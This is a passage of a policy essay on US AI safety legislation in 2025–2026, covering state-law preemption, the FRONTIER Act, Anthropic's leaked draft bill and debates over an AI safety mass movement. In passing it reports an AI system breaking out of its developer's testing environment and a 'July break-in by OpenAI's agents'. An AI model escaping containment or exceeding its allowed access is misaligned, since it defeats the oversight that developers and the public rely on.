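In both states the public votes were lopsided, and most of the weakening happened in negotiations that few people followed, much as Culpepper would predict. Newsom signed more AI bills in 2026, including AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes two of these bills, and neither has the "kill switch" that SB 1047 had.

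### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, in a short passage of a huge budget bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was in it.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort to keep the ban, with support from the White House and much of the technology industry. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, children's safety groups and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump with a large populist audience. Cruz offered Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses. She accepted, then backed out a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

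Blackburn came close to citing voters when she said the ban could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." Tennessee has a large music industry, and she announced a campaign for governor a month later, so she had reason to think about how Tennesseans might judge her.

Opposition to the ban was weaker than the 99 votes to remove it suggest. Even Cruz voted to remove it, because supporters gained nothing by publicly backing it once the deal had collapsed. The contrast between the two chambers is better evidence. The same idea passed in the House when almost nobody noticed it and lost in the Senate when senators had to vote on it separately and in public. That fits both Arnold's and Culpepper's accounts. It is weak evidence about AI safety in particular, since the campaign against the ban relied mostly on arguments about children, artists and states' rights.

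Leicht gives a similar explanation in his 2025 essay *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*. He thinks the ban failed because senators believed the opposition was genuine, and the ban's supporters had no good reply.

### The case for one national rulebook

Companies kept asking Congress to override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. Their argument has several parts.

A model released in California is available everywhere, so one state's law can set policy for the whole country. State legislators introduced about a thousand AI bills in 2025, and companies fear having to follow fifty sets of definitions, deadlines and reporting rules. Small companies can't afford the lawyers this would require, though large ones can. The federal government also has the classified knowledge needed to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The industry argues that China will catch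 up if rules slow American companies down.

Some supporters of AI safety rules accept part of this argument. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, gave the need for uniformity as a main reason for their bill. Steidler (2026), in *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, pointed to Mythos, a model that Anthropic brought to the Trump administration in April 2026 because the company considered it too dangerous to release to the public. A state government could hardly have handled such a model alone.

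The weakest argument for blocking state laws, at least for safety laws, is that they burden small companies. The main requirements of the California and New York safety laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the two laws are nearly the same. Most of the thousand state bills dealt with other things, such as fake images, hiring software and chatbots. Critics also object that Congress could block state laws now and never replace them.

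Most voters want states to keep the power to regulate AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, only 16% of likely voters, and 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating it. Half wanted states to be free to regulate AI until a federal law is in place, and 20% wanted them to keep that freedom permanently.

### Preemption becomes a bargaining chip

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, but gave up in December. Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so the White House still needed Congress to override them.

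In 2026 sponsors of AI bills began to offer preemption of state laws in return for federal safety rules. On June 4 Obernolte and Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The trade divided the people it was meant to win over. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework proposed for advanced AI, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Anthropic urged Congress that month not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous"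 federal law on catastrophic risks, according to American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026).

Party strategy also hindered legislation. House Democratic leaders were preparing their own AI agenda for the midterms, which gave them less reason to settle the issue before the election. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported that Trahan's work with a Republican put her at odds with those leaders.

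On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI rules, said the bill was an improvement but needed "critical changes" (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

### The main bills at the end of 2026

By mid-September members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. These proposals dealt most directly with severe harm:

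| Proposal | Backers | What it would do | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Require risk plans, independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, and override state laws on the same subject | In House committees since July |
| S. 2938 | Senators Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | Create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems | Sponsors asked for a vote in September |
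| "Kill switch" bill | Representatives Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require a shutdown mechanism that a person can activate | Lieu was still promoting it in September |
| Senate draft | Senators Cruz (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D) | Make companies responsible for taking care to prevent harm, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws | On hold in October |
| Anthropic draft | Anthropic | Require outside evaluations, let the government seek a court order against a dangerous model, and override state laws | Leaked in October, with changes promised |

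Several of these gained attention in September, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human survival. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that recent incidents had removed "lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do to computer systems. Bullock had noticed a similar change among Trump administration officials after the Mythos announcement in April. In both cases, new information about the models seems to have prompted the change.

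The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act didn't mention voters either. In Representative Jay Obernolte's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), six members of Congress explained their support by talking about catastrophic risk, American leadership and the problem of fifty different state laws. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. This is only weak evidence that the sponsors weren't thinking about elections, because legislators don't always admit when they are. But politicians who think an issue will win votes usually say that their constituents are asking for action.

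Senate Republican leader John Thune said of the most advanced models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). But President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson stood in the way of legislation. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and Johnson signaled that the House would not act before the election.

A draft Senate bill that emerged in mid-September, apparently from talks between Cruz and Klobuchar, would have let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and Cruz said a committee could take up a bill only after the election.

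In late October, Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar came close to a deal, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close*. Newsquawk was summarizing a report based on unnamed sources. Anthropic reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek orders against AI models, and wanted the bill to require companies to publicly disclose the risks of their systems. If the report is right, one company could hold up a bill on a subject that most voters cared about, over a provision few of them had heard of. Culpepper's theory predicts this, even though AI safety was in the news every day.

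### The leaked Anthropic draft

The dispute over the Commerce Department's power was already public. On October 16 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act and found it weaker in three main ways:

- **Evaluators.** Both bills require outside evaluations of AI models, but under Anthropic's draft evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.
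- **Stopping a model.** The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to give any weight to the department's judgment or the evaluator's. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the company, its users and the public, but the draft didn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.
- **State laws.** Both bills override California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. Anthropic's also prevents state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

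Hashim found some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including rules on company security and on what to do when a model escapes its controls. But the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined a safe model, so stronger rules would have required a new act of Congress.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill made him "viscerally angry." Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would rewrite part of it. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the company had turned its published proposals into legislative language because congressional offices wanted to see them in that form, and that the draft left out some measures the company would like to see become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill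 Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a draft is telling Congress what it would settle for.

On December 7 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the text shouldn't have looked like a finished bill and that its preemption clause was too broad. He promised to support mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, waiting periods before AI systems help build their successors, and power to delay or block a release on safety grounds. He also promised to support federal law that mainly sets a minimum states could exceed. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), reprinted his post. His promises go well beyond the October draft, and Anthropic's position on the next Senate bill will be a good test of them.

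All of these bills expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the midterms to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. Democrats will control both chambers, but Trump can veto bills, and most will still need Republican votes in the Senate.

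### A law for data centers after the vote against them

The outgoing Congress did pass one law that matters to the AI industry, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. It speeds up approval of power and infrastructure projects, which will help companies build data centers, according to Blum's *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (2026). The Senate passed its version on November 19, the House agreed to it by 249 to 176 on December 1, and Trump signed it two days later, according to Incumbent's *Where bills stand in the 119th Congress* (2026).

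Four weeks earlier, opponents of data centers had won nearly every local ballot contest. Data centers were then a more prominent issue than AI safety and had worried politicians more, but Congress still made them easier to build.

The law covers much more than data centers, including renewable energy and fossil fuels, and its title mentions affordability and jobs, so a member could vote for it to lower power bills. It also doesn't put a building in any particular town, and the next congressional election is almost two years away. In Arnold's terms, the chain from a data center back to a member's vote is long and hard to follow. A law that overrides state AI safety rules would also be hard to trace to a member's vote, since the harm it allowed might not appear for years.

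### What congressional staff expect

In April 2026, Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff in its survey *The Canvass* which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. AI or data centers were named by 6% (7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff), compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living, 74% for the economy, 37% for health care and 14% for energy.

The staff were about right, judging by the polls that made voters choose between issues. Their survey came before the July break-in by OpenAI's agents and before most of the fights over data centers. But the category already included data centers, so fewer than 6% would have named AI safety.

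When a congressional office doesn't expect an issue to affect how people vote, it can listen to whoever contacts it. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), the political scientists Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found that senior congressional staff often misjudged what their constituents thought about policy, and that staff with more contact with business groups tended to misjudge it more. If the same is true for AI, organized groups influence both what Congress does and what it thinks the public wants.

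Advocates try to correct this with local polls. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reported two surveys from early 2026, one of 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts and one of 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races. In each survey, 81% preferred AI guardrails to no regulation. These polls can persuade a House member that voters agree with a safety bill, but not that they will remember how the member voted.

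### Who could reward or punish a legislator

A poll becomes a threat only if some organization can tell voters what their representative did. The groups with an interest in AI have very different strengths:

| Type of group | Examples | Size | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, AI Policy Network, PauseAI | Small staffs and few members, mostly paid for by donors | Drafting bills, lobbying, polling, protests |
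| Unions | AFL-CIO, a federation that includes SAG-AFTRA | About 15 million members in its unions, who pay dues | Endorsements, canvassing, strikes, contracts |
| Parents' groups | ParentsTogether, Common Sense Media | ParentsTogether counts over 3 million members | Testimony by families, petitions, ballot measures |
| Religious groups | Southern Baptist Convention, US Catholic bishops | Over 12 million Southern Baptists and tens of millions of Catholics | Resolutions, letters to Congress, preaching |
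| Industry | US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the AI companies | Members are companies, and the Chamber spends over $60 million a year on lobbying | Lobbying, advertising, super PACs |

The safety groups have money but few voters. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, received about $665 million in cryptocurrency from one donor in 2021. More than 100,000 people signed its October 2025 call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, but signing a statement takes much less effort than the work gun owners do for the NRA. No safety group could credibly tell a House member that thousands of people in the district would follow its advice when voting.

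Unions could make such a threat, but they mostly want other things. In 2023 and 2024 the Teamsters, with about 1.3 million members, got California's legislature to pass bills requiring a human in driverless trucks, but Newsom vetoed both. Even a union that large lost to the technology industry on its own priority, so it has little reason to use its influence to push for testing AI models. According to Mills, younger union members in Michigan told Andrew Mamo they were stressed about their careers. A union would naturally respond to that worry with demands about layoffs.

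Parents' groups have the most persuasive witnesses, because some parents have lost children after long conversations with chatbots. Groups can also threaten a company directly with a ballot measure. Common Sense Media proposed one in California on children's use of AI, and in January 2026 OpenAI dropped its competing proposal and joined the group in a compromise. About half the states allow citizens to put laws on the ballot, but none had yet voted on a measure about catastrophic AI risk.

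Unlike AI safety groups, churches have members in every district who meet every week. Southern Baptists passed a resolution on AI in 2023, and the Catholic bishops sent Congress a list of AI principles in 2025. Both documents focus more on human dignity than on extinction. Neither church has told its members to vote against a politician over AI.

Industry groups represent few voters but can lobby on every draft of a bill. They have the most influence over definitions, thresholds and enforcement powers, the parts of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act that changed most.

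### Whether to build a mass movement

AI safety advocates disagree about whether to seek the kind of support that unions and churches have. Leicht's 2025 essay is the most detailed case against doing so.

He argues that a popular movement needs simple, stable demands, and that AI safety can't offer them. A movement that had formed around limits on models as powerful as GPT-4, released in 2023, would now be asking for something unworkable. The demands also changed between SB 1047 and Amodei's list in December 2026, which includes waiting periods that hardly anyone was discussing in 2024. Supporters also couldn't see progress, because nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling the way a road safety campaign can count deaths.

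Leicht predicts that such a movement would drift toward more popular causes, such as jobs, the environment or hostility to big technology companies. He also expects opponents to call it "astroturf," meaning fake grassroots support paid for by wealthy donors, which would lead politicians to stop trusting the real public support that already exists. In his view, a politician cares about 5,000 anti-AI voters only because they are a sign that many more people feel the same way, and they would no longer be one if donors had recruited them. Arnold's point about voters who could be stirred up later is similar.

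He would rather see groups that each speak for one constituency. His model is Encode, which combined its standing as a youth organization with work on laws against sexual images of children.

Others think the expert strategy has already failed. Transformer argued that researchers raised the alarm before building a broad coalition, which left frightened people with no political outlet. It linked this to an attack on an AI chief executive that some of the public celebrated, and predicted more anger of that kind unless someone channels it into politics. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends going to town halls, unions and churches and treating people as equals, even if their reasons for worrying about AI differ. NationofChange's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025) compares AI with climate change, where activists turned scattered local complaints into one global demand.

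Some positions fall in between. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues that the field can't avoid politics while it asks governments for licensing and treaties, but should take no position on other issues such as immigration or housing, because each extra cause would make the field less credible to people who disagree. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an organizer suggests that the different groups might find a common goal if they met regularly, though many people in the field doubt it.

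The events of 2026 support parts of both cases. The largest public campaign about AI opposed data centers, which is roughly the drift Leicht predicted, although AI safety groups didn't start it. Opponents also attacked the safety side over the source of its money, as Micah Lasher did with Bores in New York. But that money came from a company and a rich investor, so opponents could have made the same criticism without any movement.

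Warnings from insiders and a series of incidents drew Congress's attention to several bills in September without mass protests, which is how the expert strategy is supposed to work. But the experts couldn't get a vote on any of them. Johnson could send the House home for six weeks because no group had enough organized members in Republican districts to make that politically risky, and one company's objections were reportedly enough to stall the Senate.
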